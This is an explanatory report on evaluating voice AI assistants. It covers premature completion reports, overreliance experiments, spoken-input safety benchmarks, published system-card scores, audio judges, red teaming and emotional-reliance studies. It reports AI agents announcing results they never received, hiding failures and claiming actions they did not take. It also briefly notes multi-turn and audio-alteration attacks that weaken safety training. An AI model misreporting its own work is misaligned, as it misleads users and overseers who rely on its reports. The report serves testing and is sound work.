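A voice model that delegates a task to a background model keeps talking while it waits, so it can announce a result it hasn't received.

GPT-Live can state a booking result before the booking service has returned one. OpenAI sends the model's audio along a fast path and runs delegated work separately, so that a slow booking service doesn't interrupt the conversation, but nothing in the audio path forces the voice to wait for the booking. OpenAI's sample instructions for the voice model therefore include the line "Do not guess the result while waiting," which the model may not always follow.

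Suppose a caller wants to move a dental appointment to Thursday at two. The assistant can get ahead of the work at several points:

| What has happened so far | An accurate report | A false or premature one |
|---|---|---|
| No work has started | "Would you like me to check Thursday?" | "I'm checking that now." |
| A search is running | "I'm looking at Thursday's appointments." | "Two o'clock is free." |
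| The booking request has gone out, but no reply has come | "I've asked for two o'clock and I'm waiting for confirmation." | "You're booked for two." |
| The clinic's system has refused the booking | "That time is no longer available." | "You're all set." |

The first row is easy to overlook. OpenAI warns developers that when an assistant says something like "I'm checking that", it does not confirm that any work has begun. The caller might wait a minute while the assistant does nothing.

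To test for premature reports, a team can delay the booking tool by ten seconds and make it fail on half the calls. The failures are needed because the model's guesses are often right. If a clinic's system accepts 95% of bookings, only one premature "you're booked" in 20 will be false, and a tester who checks only the final record will miss the other 19. During the delay, the simulated caller should ask "Is that done?", because a direct question is most likely to make the model guess.

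The tester then compares two times in the log:

a report is premature if the assistant states the result before the tool's confirmation reaches it

GPT-Live's transcript of its own speech includes start and end times, which makes this comparison fairly easy to automate. The opposite error, where a background task finishes but the user never hears the answer, also needs checking. A log entry marked "completed" doesn't prove that the assistant told the user anything.

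Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the voice model informed. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the application silently sends the note "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked." The second sentence lets the model answer truthfully if the caller asks. The application should send the spoken confirmation only after the booking succeeds, and say that the outcome is unclear if the connection drops partway through. It should also discard the result of any request that the caller has since changed.

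A voice model that waits for the background model's report can still pass on a falsehood, because the report itself may be false. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes text agents that hid failures, or said they had done things they hadn't, when an obstacle such as a missing download tool blocked their work. In the customer-service tests described earlier, one voice agent said it had updated an address when it had changed nothing. The application should therefore confirm bookings from the booking system's record rather than the background model's summary.

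### When a false report counts as deception

A false statement is a mistake if the assistant had poor information, such as an outdated web page that lists the wrong closing time. It is closer to deception if the assistant had information that contradicted what it said. For example, an assistant that says "I've checked their website" without opening it has misled the user about its own work, even if the closing time it gives is right.

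Testers can tell the two apart without deciding whether a model has intentions. They can record what information had reached the voice model when it spoke, then check whether its statement about its own actions matched that record. Scoring from a transcript alone would miss most cases, because "I've checked their website" reads the same whether or not the assistant checked it.

Interpreting a deception rate from a system card, such as OpenAI's for GPT-Live-1.1, requires knowing how the test established the truth, whether it used spoken conversations, and whether delegation was on. A low rate in single exchanges where every tool works would be weak evidence of how the assistant would answer a caller who asks three times whether a delayed payment has gone through.

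### A procedure for measuring overreliance

Waiting for an assistant to make mistakes is slow, since a good one makes few. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a faster method. People worked on three tasks under a time limit, using a text assistant and a search engine. The experimenters put plausible false information into the assistant's answers and measured how much of it ended up in people's final work. They also logged people's actions during the tasks, which can show whether someone tried to check the answers.

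A team can adapt this for speech as follows:

1. Write questions about the product's real subject matter with answers that an expert has checked. Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to score.
2. Ask each participant to answer alone first.
3. Give them the assistant's answer, with known errors planted in some of the answers. One group hears the answers and a similar group reads the same words.
4. Record each final decision, any follow-up questions, and how sure the person is.
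5. Count how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.
6. Tell participants afterwards which answers were false, and make sure they have the right ones.

The following numbers are invented. There are two groups of 20 people, and each person answers ten yes-or-no questions, for a total of 200 decisions per group. The assistant is wrong on four of the ten questions. Both groups did equally well without the assistant.

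| | Alone | After hearing the answer | After reading the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions where the assistant was wrong (out of 80) | 28 | 48 | 32 |
| Wrong decisions where the assistant was right (out of 120) | 42 | 12 | 24 |
| Correct decisions overall (out of 200) | 130 | 140 | 144 |

The main result is that listeners accepted more of the wrong answers than readers did, 60% (48 of 80) against 40% (32 of 80). In each group, 28 of those decisions were already wrong before the assistant answered, so the spoken errors added 20 wrong decisions and the written ones added 4. Listeners also rejected fewer right answers (10% against 20%), so the two groups' overall scores are almost the same and don't show the difference in how many wrong answers they accepted.

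Which format is better depends on how often the real assistant is wrong and what each error costs. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and 950 are right:

wrong answers accepted: 50 × 60% = 30 by listeners, and 50 × 40% = 20 by readers

right answers rejected: 950 × 10% = 95 by listeners, and 950 × 20% = 190 by readers

Reading leads people to accept ten fewer wrong answers but reject 95 more right ones. It is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is likely for a drug dose but unlikely for a film's starting time.

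This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer, which is probably wrong. Someone who notices two errors in ten answers will grow suspicious, so a study with many planted errors is likely to understate overreliance. Planting one error in 20 answers is more realistic but requires many more participants. A sensible compromise is to put the errors late in the session, after participants have developed some trust in the assistant.

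The same set-up can test the effect of vocal confidence. Testers record the same words in an assured voice and again with hesitations. They then keep the voice fixed and add "I'm not certain, but" to one version. If the assured voice raises acceptance of wrong and right answers equally, it makes people more compliant without helping them tell good answers from bad. Participants who have used the assistant for months may respond differently from new users, particularly if they have become attached to it.

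### Which remedies work?

An assistant can express uncertainty in a few words, but this helps only if it hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it hedges everything, people learn to ignore the hedge or to reject correct answers. Testers can group answers by how sure the assistant sounded and measure what share of each group was right. If "I'm sure" answers are right 80% of the time and "I think" answers 78%, the listener learns almost nothing from the wording. The caveat should probably come before the fact, because a user may interrupt or walk away as soon as they hear a number. Researchers still need to test whether this reduces overreliance on current voice assistants.

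There is better evidence for showing sources on screen, though it comes from studies of text answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people checked AI-generated answers containing known errors, using the full reference document, passages retrieved from it, or an AI model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People worked faster with the retrieved passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. The AI explanations were also quick to use, but people trusted them too much and made more mistakes. A voice assistant should therefore show the relevant lines of the source and not rely only on a second model's judgment of the answer. This conflicts somewhat with what users say they want, since participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* considered explanations important for judging ChatGPT's answers.

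*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI answer about research papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants reported less trust in the AI with this interface than with a plain one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. A team that measured only trust ratings would therefore have judged the interface a success. The careful layout may have made the whole system seem trustworthy even as the details made people doubt the AI. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect on reliance.

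Sources on a screen are no use to someone who is driving, has a phone in a pocket or cannot see the display. ChatGPT Voice can show visual cards for topics such as weather, stocks and sports, but these only help people who are looking at the screen. The assistant could also briefly name its source aloud ("according to the label" or "I'm going from memory") and offer to send the link. Testers should check that these statements are true.

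Of the methods tested in speech, read-backs before an action have the strongest results, but they address only the narrower problem of misheard details. In the tests by Ray and Barres described earlier, they helped voice agents record callers' details correctly but made calls longer. Read-backs rely on the caller knowing the right value, so they can't catch a false claim that the caller believes. For example, if an assistant wrongly says that a fare is refundable, a caller who believes it will still confirm the purchase.

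In that case, the application should check the fact that the decision depends on against a record, then include it in the read-back, for example, "This ticket is non-refundable. Shall I buy it?" OpenAI advises developers to enforce permissions and required confirmations in the application. This is safer than relying on the voice model to apply them, because the application blocks the purchase until the check is done.

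## Testing whether safety training holds in speech

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for dangerous help and to respond carefully to people who may be at risk. Developers have long tested this training mainly with typed prompts, but a model that passes those tests may still respond differently when someone says the same words aloud. Checking for this requires a voice-native evaluation, which is a safety test that uses spoken audio as input.

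### What changes when a request is spoken

Refusals seem to carry over to speech fairly well. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models on the same material as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds, in English and Chinese. The models refused explicitly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. Other safeguards often weakened in speech. For example, the models were worse at protecting secrets such as account numbers.

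The direction of the change can also differ between models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that the open model Phi4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio than to text, while Qwen2, also open, did the opposite. The differences were small, but a team can't assume it knows which type of input will draw more toxic replies from its own model.

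Safe behaviour includes advising users to get help when they need it, and this seems to suffer more in speech than refusals do. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a 120-word first-person account in which the speaker gets into a fight over a bottle of perfume, falls down the stairs and hits their head. Ten people recorded it. The researchers then gave the account to four companies' assistants, in typed and spoken form, and collected 30 replies from each app. They counted how many replies told the user to get medical care, because British medical guidance is to encourage anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek medical advice at once.

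| | Typed: advised medical care | Spoken: advised medical care | Typed: median words | Spoken: median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

Spoken replies are usually shorter, which leaves less room for advice. Lee and colleagues argue that length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its typed ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT's spoken replies ranged from 16 to 231 words, and the ones without the advice had a median of only 26. Gemini provides better evidence. Through Google's developer interface, its replies to the recording had a median of 45 words, and all 30 included the advice. But the interface and the app ran different Gemini models, which could also explain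 why their results differed. Even a short reply has room for the advice, since "You hit your head, so please see a doctor today" is only ten words.

In the same study, none of the 120 replies that came through the companies' developer interfaces asked whether the user was safe, compared with 49 of the 120 from the voice apps. Developers who build on these models therefore can't assume that their products will behave like the companies' own apps. The study used a single story, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how large they are in general.

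Sometimes the words are harmless and only the sound reveals the risk, as when a child asks how to change a ceiling light bulb, or a user asks about a medical condition while other people are talking nearby. Wang and colleagues found much larger failures in these cases than with harmful words, even though they had reminded the models that the speaker's voice and the background might matter. Models had the same trouble acting on tone of voice in the tests described earlier.

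### How to build the test

The main principle is to change one thing at a time, so that a failure points to its cause. Based on the design that Wang and colleagues used, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Write each request along with the response it should get.
2. Prepare a typed version, a clean recording, and recordings with different speakers and background sounds, all with the same words.
3. For risks that only the sound reveals, use pairs of recordings like those recommended earlier for testing tone, such as the same request from an adult and from a child.
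4. Check that the transcript of each such request is harmless by itself, and that a text model responds properly when the prompt states the missing fact, such as "the speaker is a child". If it doesn't, the problem isn't specific to speech.
5. Ask the model directly whether it hears a child or an adult, to separate missed cues from ignored ones.
6. Repeat some of the tests with human recordings, in case the results depend on the synthetic voice.

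The team should test the finished product as well as the model on its own, and include multi-turn conversations. Wang and colleagues found that attackers who worked towards a harmful request over several turns weakened the models' safety behaviour in both text and speech.

Scoring needs care because a model that mishears a harmful request may give a harmless reply by accident. *RedVox* (2026), which tested spoken harmful requests in five languages, found this most clearly in OpenAI's GPT-Realtime2. Unrelated replies inflated its count of safe responses, which suggests that it had trouble understanding non-native speakers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team makes 100 harmful requests in each form:

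| | Refused | Unrelated reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Spoken | 66 | 25 | 9 |

If every reply that isn't harmful counts as safe, speech looks slightly safer, at 91% against 90%. But the model understood only 75 of the spoken requests:

harmful replies to requests it understood = 9 / 75 = 12%

The model is therefore a little less safe in speech, and it will become less safe in practice if someone improves its speech recognition without improving its safety training. Testers should report unrelated replies as a separate category.

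The "safety awareness rate" in VoxSafeBench can give models too much credit for noticing a risk, because it counts both replies that decline because of the cue and replies that mention the cue but answer anyway. A model that tells a child "you sound young, so be careful" and then explains how to change the bulb would count as aware. The two kinds of reply are worth reporting separately because only declining avoids giving the child instructions for a dangerous task.

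### The two test sets for GPT-Live

OpenAI built new evaluations for voice and published the scores in its July 2026 system card for GPT-Live. The evaluations used two sets of prompts and compared each GPT-Live model with the version of Advanced Voice Mode it replaced.

The production prompts come from the conversations of users who agreed to share their audio. OpenAI filtered out ineligible recordings, took steps to remove personal information, and built each category around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not yet responded ideally.

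OpenAI made the synthetic prompts by using its safety policies to generate text aimed at difficult and rare cases, then converting that text to speech. These prompts focus even more on areas where OpenAI expected its existing models to do badly.

The table gives the scores for the larger model, GPT-Live-1. A higher score means safer replies, and a score of 0.96 presumably means that 96% of replies were acceptable.

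| | Production: Advanced Voice Mode | Production: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
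| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

In OpenAI's update to its GPT-5 safety report, "mental health" covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and "emotional reliance" covers output related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The labels probably mean the same in the voice tests.

GPT-Live-1 is clearly better in several categories. On production prompts, its failure rate fell from 11% to 4% for self-harm and from 26% to 3% for illicit behaviour. On synthetic prompts about mental health, it fell from 43% to 16%, which is still about one reply in six.

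GPT-Live-1 mini, the model free users get, scored 0.92 on production prompts about self-harm, failing about twice as often as the larger model. On the production prompts, it scored 0.78 for emotional reliance, the same as its predecessor.

The two sets disagree most on emotional reliance. GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91 on the synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the production ones. OpenAI's general explanation for such differences is that synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include users who keep pushing. This seems plausible for emotional reliance in particular, because a model can easily learn to respond well to "you're the only one I need", but a user may never say anything so plain. The production score probably deserves more weight for this category.

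It is less clear whether the model receives speech in the production test. OpenAI writes that it transcribes the users' audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates that response. If the model receives the transcript, the test uses what people said aloud but removes their voices, so it would not fully count as voice-native. The transcript may instead be only for the grader, in which case the model receives the original audio. The synthetic prompts reach the model as audio, but in a computer-generated voice. So neither set definitely tests how GPT-Live responds to the voice of a real person in distress.

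### Why the scores are not failure rates

A score of 0.96 on self-harm does not mean that GPT-Live-1 mishandles 4% of conversations about self-harm. OpenAI chose hard prompts on purpose, and it states that neither set reflects how well the models perform in real usage. To estimate failures in use, a team also needs to know how common the hard cases are and how often the model fails on easier ones:

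failures = hard conversations × failure rate on hard ones + easier conversations × failure rate on easier ones

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that 2,000 of a million conversations involve self-harm, and that the model fails on 4% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the easier ones. If 200 of the 2,000 are hard:

200 × 4% + 1,800 × 0.1% ≈ 10 failures

If 1,000 of them are hard:

1,000 × 4% + 1,000 × 0.1% = 41 failures

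The same test score is consistent with either result. The choice of prompts also affects comparisons between models. A set of prompts built around the weak points of Advanced Voice Mode will show whether OpenAI fixed them, but it may miss new ones, such as those that arise because GPT-Live can speak while the user is still talking.

In its safety report for the text model GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes such offline evaluations as closer to a worst case, whereas online measurements can show how common a problem is among live users. According to the GPT-Live card, OpenAI can also measure this for the voice models, but the card gives no figures.

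### When a drop is "not statistically significant"

OpenAI calls the fall in the emotional reliance score from 0.88 to 0.82 a slight regression and notes that it is not statistically significant. Given the number of prompts, a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance, but the result does not show that the two models are equally safe.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or name the statistical test. The simplest test treats the two models' results as separate samples. If each model answers *n* prompts, the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is:

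standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 / *n* + 0.82 × 0.18 / *n*) = √(0.2532 / *n*)

By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With 100 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.05, so the scores would have to differ by about 0.10, and a drop of 0.06 is well below that. The true change could plausibly be anything from a serious decline of 16 percentage points to a small improvement of 4.

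For a drop of 0.06 to reach significance:

*n* = 0.2532 × (1.96 / 0.06)² ≈ 270 prompts per model

Even 270 prompts would be too few for a team that wanted to be reasonably sure of catching such a drop. If the true fall were exactly six points, the measured fall would come out smaller than that about half the time, and the test would miss it. To detect it four times in five, the team would need to replace 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84:

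*n* = 0.2532 × (2.80 / 0.06)² ≈ 550 prompts per model

A test needs fewer prompts if both models answer the same ones and the tester compares only those where their results differed. Suppose that out of 150 prompts, the old model alone passed 12 and the new model alone passed 3. The new model's score is six points lower, as before, but a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so this drop is statistically significant. Published safety scores would be much easier to interpret if companies reported the number of prompts and the number where the old and new models differed.

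GPT-Live-1 may or may not have got worse at handling emotional reliance, but the production prompts provide no evidence that it got better. If the drop is real, failures on these prompts rose by half, from 12% to 18%. Collecting more prompts could help show whether it is.

### Grading the words and the sound

A person or a model has to judge whether each reply is acceptable. The cheapest method is to have a text model read a transcript. This works for many questions, such as whether the assistant explained how to make a weapon. But a transcript omits tone, timing, and any faults in the audio. For example, "I'm really sorry you're going through this" would seem acceptable in a transcript even if the voice sounded amused.

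A transcript can even hide that the speech was unintelligible. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a Gemini model was given only the transcripts of 40 one-minute clips from Moshi and PersonaPlex, and it labelled half of them as gibberish. Eight people then listened to the clips. The model's labels matched the majority judgement on 36 clips, and the listeners heard gibberish in the other four, which the model had not labelled as gibberish.

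That is 90% agreement, but the experiment used equal numbers of flagged and unflagged clips. Of the 20 clips that Gemini passed, four (20%) were gibberish. If that rate held for 1,000 clips, of which Gemini flagged 100 and passed 900, Gemini would catch 100 bad clips and miss 180. Twenty clips are too few to make the 20% figure reliable, but the four misses show why testers should listen to some of the replies that a transcript judge has passed.

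An audio judge, a model that listens to the recording, could in principle catch these problems. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini models with three trained human raters at Salesforce, a business software company. The comparison used 209 recordings: 152 customer-service conversations and 57 clips with deliberately damaged audio. The judges rated eight qualities, such as clarity and natural delivery, from 1 to 5.

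For six of the eight qualities, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings were within one point of the average human rating on 60 to 92% of recordings. For the other two, overall fidelity and how well the agent matched the caller's pace, they were that close on fewer than half. On five qualities, its rankings of the recordings agreed with the human rankings about as well as the human rankings agreed with each other.

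Both results are less impressive than they sound. The highest agreement, 92%, was for handling accents, where the human ratings averaged 4.88, so a program that gave every recording a 5 would probably have done about as well. The human raters hardly agreed with each other about which recordings were better. For clear speech, the correlation between their ratings was 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Gemini's correlation with them was 0.08, so it agreed with the raters as much as they agreed with each other only because they agreed so little.

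When Sayyad and colleagues distorted the sound by cutting off its loudest peaks, human raters lowered their audio clarity ratings on all eight clips the researchers compared, while Gemini lowered its clarity ratings on none. Gemini did rate four of the clips lower for natural delivery, so the distortion affected its ratings, but in a different category.

Changing the judge can also change the scores. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash came within a point of the human ratings at least 60% of the time on each of the eight qualities. But Gemini 3.1 Pro rated audio clarity 1.5 points lower than the humans did on average, and came within a point of their ratings on only 35% of recordings. A team that switched to it might mistakenly think its assistant had got worse. Sayyad and colleagues recommend comparing a new judge with human ratings on a small sample before relying on it.

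Other evidence on audio judges is similarly mixed. In the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human experts 76.2% of the time about sound events in 200 clips. Allowing for chance, which would have produced about 55% agreement, gives a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (0.762 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.47

The judge achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. It is reliable enough to sort through large numbers of clips, but not to decide alone whether a reply to a suicidal caller was acceptable.

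Neither study tested safety judgements. An audio judge that can rate clarity may not detect a flirtatious tone in a reply to a child, or a bored tone in a reply to someone who mentioned an overdose. A team can test this by recording acceptable words in an unacceptable tone, mixing these recordings with acceptable ones, and checking whether the judge can tell them apart.

The main reason to use automatic judges is that they are cheaper than people. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that three people need about 35 hours to rate 100 five-minute conversations, while the automatic judge costs a few dollars. A sensible approach is to have a text model check the words of every reply and an audio model check for obvious faults in the sound. People would listen to all the serious failures, a random sample of the passes, and every reply about self-harm in the final test before release.

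### Red teaming the voice

Fixed test sets cover the problems that someone thought of in advance. Red teamers look for others, and they can adapt to what the assistant does. For GPT-Live, OpenAI used internal and external red teamers working in several languages. They first tested the model before it had any safety training, to establish a baseline, and then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. The categories included:

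- voices that sound like a child's
- impersonation
- identifying speakers, and guessing sensitive traits from a voice
- self-harm
- emotional reliance
- scams and manipulation
- changes to the audio itself

The last category matters because people can sometimes get past a model's safety training by altering how a request sounds without changing its words.

The red teamers worked with the surrounding safeguards switched off. Their results show only what the training achieves by itself, so the complete system needs a separate round of red teaming.

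OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes for the early problems were robust, but it does not say how many people took part, how many attempts they made or how often they succeeded. The production score for emotional reliance is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because emotional reliance was one of the areas OpenAI had chosen for more work.

The red-teaming categories for GPT-Live included child-sounding voices, scams and speaker identification, but OpenAI published no scores for these three. A team could turn each into a repeatable test. For example, the child-voice test in VoxSafeBench has 400 items in which the request stays the same and only the speaker's apparent age changes. When red teamers find a failure, developers can add it to such a test set and rerun the set after every update.

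### GPT-Live-1.1 and Google's Live models

The July scores apply only to GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini. A team that uses GPT-Live-1.1 should start with OpenAI's separate system card for that model. It should compare the old and new models within a single card, because OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models and may differ from those it published at launch. OpenAI may also have changed the prompts. If a score has fallen, the calculation above gives a rough idea of how many prompts are needed to tell a real decline from chance.

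Google has disclosed much less about safety in speech. Google DeepMind's March 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live lists the content its policies are meant to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The list omits emotional reliance. The card also lists the types of evaluation Google carried out, including automated tests, human evaluations by specialist teams, and a review before release. It gives no safety scores, so readers can't tell how often the model failed or whether it did worse in speech than in text.

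For the most severe risks, Google DeepMind relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model than Flash Live. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reach the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so Google DeepMind concludes that Flash Live is unlikely to reach them either. This argument is reasonable for capabilities such as helping to build a weapon, since a weaker model should be less able to help. It does not work for the everyday risks of a voice assistant, because a less capable model may be more likely to miss that a caller is a child or to leave out the advice to see a doctor.

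The Flash Live model card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model it is based on, for known limitations and the measures Google took against risks. A developer choosing between Google's and OpenAI's voice models therefore can't compare their safety from these documents. They could instead give both models the same few hundred spoken requests, along with typed versions, and have people listen to the replies.

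## Measuring emotional reliance over weeks of use

The signs of emotional reliance, such as compulsive use, show up in how a person behaves over time. A widower who chats with his assistant on a Tuesday evening may simply be enjoying the company. If he does so every evening, can't fall asleep without it and no longer returns his daughter's calls, something has gone wrong, but Tuesday's recording could be identical in both cases. A test of one conversation can show how the assistant responds to someone who already seems dependent, but testers have to follow people for weeks to learn whether the assistant makes them dependent.

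### Where reliance becomes harmful

Overreliance on an AI's factual answers is fairly easy to define as accepting an answer that is wrong or harmful. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no equivalent test for comfort. Setting a limit on intensity would mean deciding how much emotional support from an AI is too much, so the paper looks at whether the use has become compulsive or exclusive, or has reduced the person's autonomy. It calls any use of an AI for emotional support "emotional reliance" and the harmful kind "emotional overreliance", while OpenAI's "emotional reliance" category covers only the unhealthy kind.

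Minutes of use are a poor measure of emotional reliance. A woman nursing her dying father might talk to an assistant for an hour a night and still ring her sister. A man who talks to one for ten minutes a day, but won't answer his girlfriend's messages until he has checked his reply with it, is closer to unhealthy reliance.

### Grading the assistant or watching the user

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, using a language model to check replies against its policies on unhealthy attachment. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. Like the GPT-Live tests described earlier, this test uses deliberately hard cases, so its scores don't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

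A test like this measures the assistant's replies. Someone could receive faultless replies and still call the assistant fifteen times a day.

Nguyen and colleagues drew on earlier research to list 14 user behaviours that can signal overreliance. The behaviours fall into three groups: treating the AI as a companion, letting it take over emotional support or decisions, and feeling distress when the relationship is disrupted. A separate list contains 35 harms to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. Keeping the lists separate lets researchers check whether the behaviours and harms occur together.

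They then applied both lists to 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that were only role-play. Three to five researchers labelled each history independently, then kept the labels that most of them supported. Their median agreement before discussion was 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They also tested whether open language models could find the same behaviours. The table shows the best result for eight of the 14 behaviours. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

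| Behaviour | Times seen | Histories (of 114) | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the AI about one's private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treating it as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Letting it judge one's feelings | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Saying that only the AI can meet one's needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
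| Saying one needn't talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but this doesn't mean that most of these people relied on the AI too much. The two most common behaviours were confiding in the AI and treating it as a companion, which Nguyen and colleagues don't consider harmful by themselves. Harm linked to the AI appeared in 12 histories (10.5%). Five histories contained 60.7% of all the messages that showed one of the behaviours.

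Harm often appeared alongside the behaviours, partly because the two lists overlap. "Emotional dependence" is listed as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm. Dependency was the harm in 11 of the 25 times that emotional dependence occurred together with a harm.

In a real product, most of these detectors' alarms could be false, as with the distress detector described earlier, because real cases are rare. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on sets with one real case for every four others. Take exclusivity, where a user says that only the AI can meet their needs. Suppose a detector finds 95% of such messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which would give it an F1 of about 0.96 in the test. In the full collection, with 16 cases in 12,726 user messages:

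share of detections that are right = (95% × 16) / (95% × 16 + 1% × 12,710) ≈ 11%

A team could use such a detector to choose conversations for a person to review, but not to decide by itself that a user has a problem.

The last two rows of the table show the main limitation. Withdrawing from other people and being unable to stay away are central to the definition of overreliance, yet they were the rarest behaviours and no detector found them. This is partly because many of the histories were short, with a median of only about two and a half hours among the 63 users whose records included dates. Compulsive use also shows up in when and how often someone returns, and a widower who has stopped calling his daughter may never mention it to the assistant, so testers need usage logs and direct questions to users as well as transcripts.

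### The four-week trial of voice and text

The most direct evidence about voice comes from a ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned adults in the United States to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person a type of conversation. A day's prompt might ask the personal group to get help reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the non-personal group to discuss whether remote work makes companies more productive. The third group could talk about anything.

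Combining the three modes with the three conversation types gave nine groups. Participants were supposed to talk to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. They answered questionnaires about four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. The loneliness questionnaire had eight items, each scored from 1 to 4.

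The reported results changed between versions of the paper. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT team, summarises the early findings. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports the later ones.

| | Early version, March 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
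| Voice compared with text | Better with brief use, worse with prolonged daily use | No significant effect |
| Engaging voice | No worse than a neutral voice or text | No significant effect |
| Personal conversations | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use at moderate usage | No significant effect |
| Non-personal conversations | More dependence, especially with heavy use | No significant effect |
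| More daily use | Worse outcomes | Worse outcomes |

News coverage of the trial mostly dates from the early version, so the claim that voice helps at first and then harms is still in circulation. The revised version deserves more weight. Comparing two voices with text, and two conversation types with open conversation, on four outcomes makes 16 comparisons. If none of them had a real effect and they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

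1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The early version also tested whether each effect changed with daily use, which added more chances of a false positive. Those effects were small, and the strongest link between conversation type and the effect of usage had a coefficient of 0.05, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.05.

The revised result doesn't show that voice is harmless. If the modes were equally popular, about 327 people finished in each. The smallest difference that a comparison of two groups would detect four times in five, in standard deviations, is:

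smallest difference = 2.80 × √(2 × (1 − r²) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of people per group and *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores. With *n* = 327 and an assumed correlation of 0.8, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is 0.13 standard deviations. A later trial, described below, found an effect of AI on loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, which this trial would probably not have detected.

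Participants were less lonely on average at the end of the trial, but all of them used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether it was responsible. People may also feel better because it is spring or because researchers are asking how they are. Participants used ChatGPT very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about someone who talks to an assistant for three hours every night.

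### What heavy use can and cannot show

In both versions and in every group, people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less. Trusting the chatbot more and finding it more socially attractive were also associated with greater dependence and problematic use. But Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT more, so loneliness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it.

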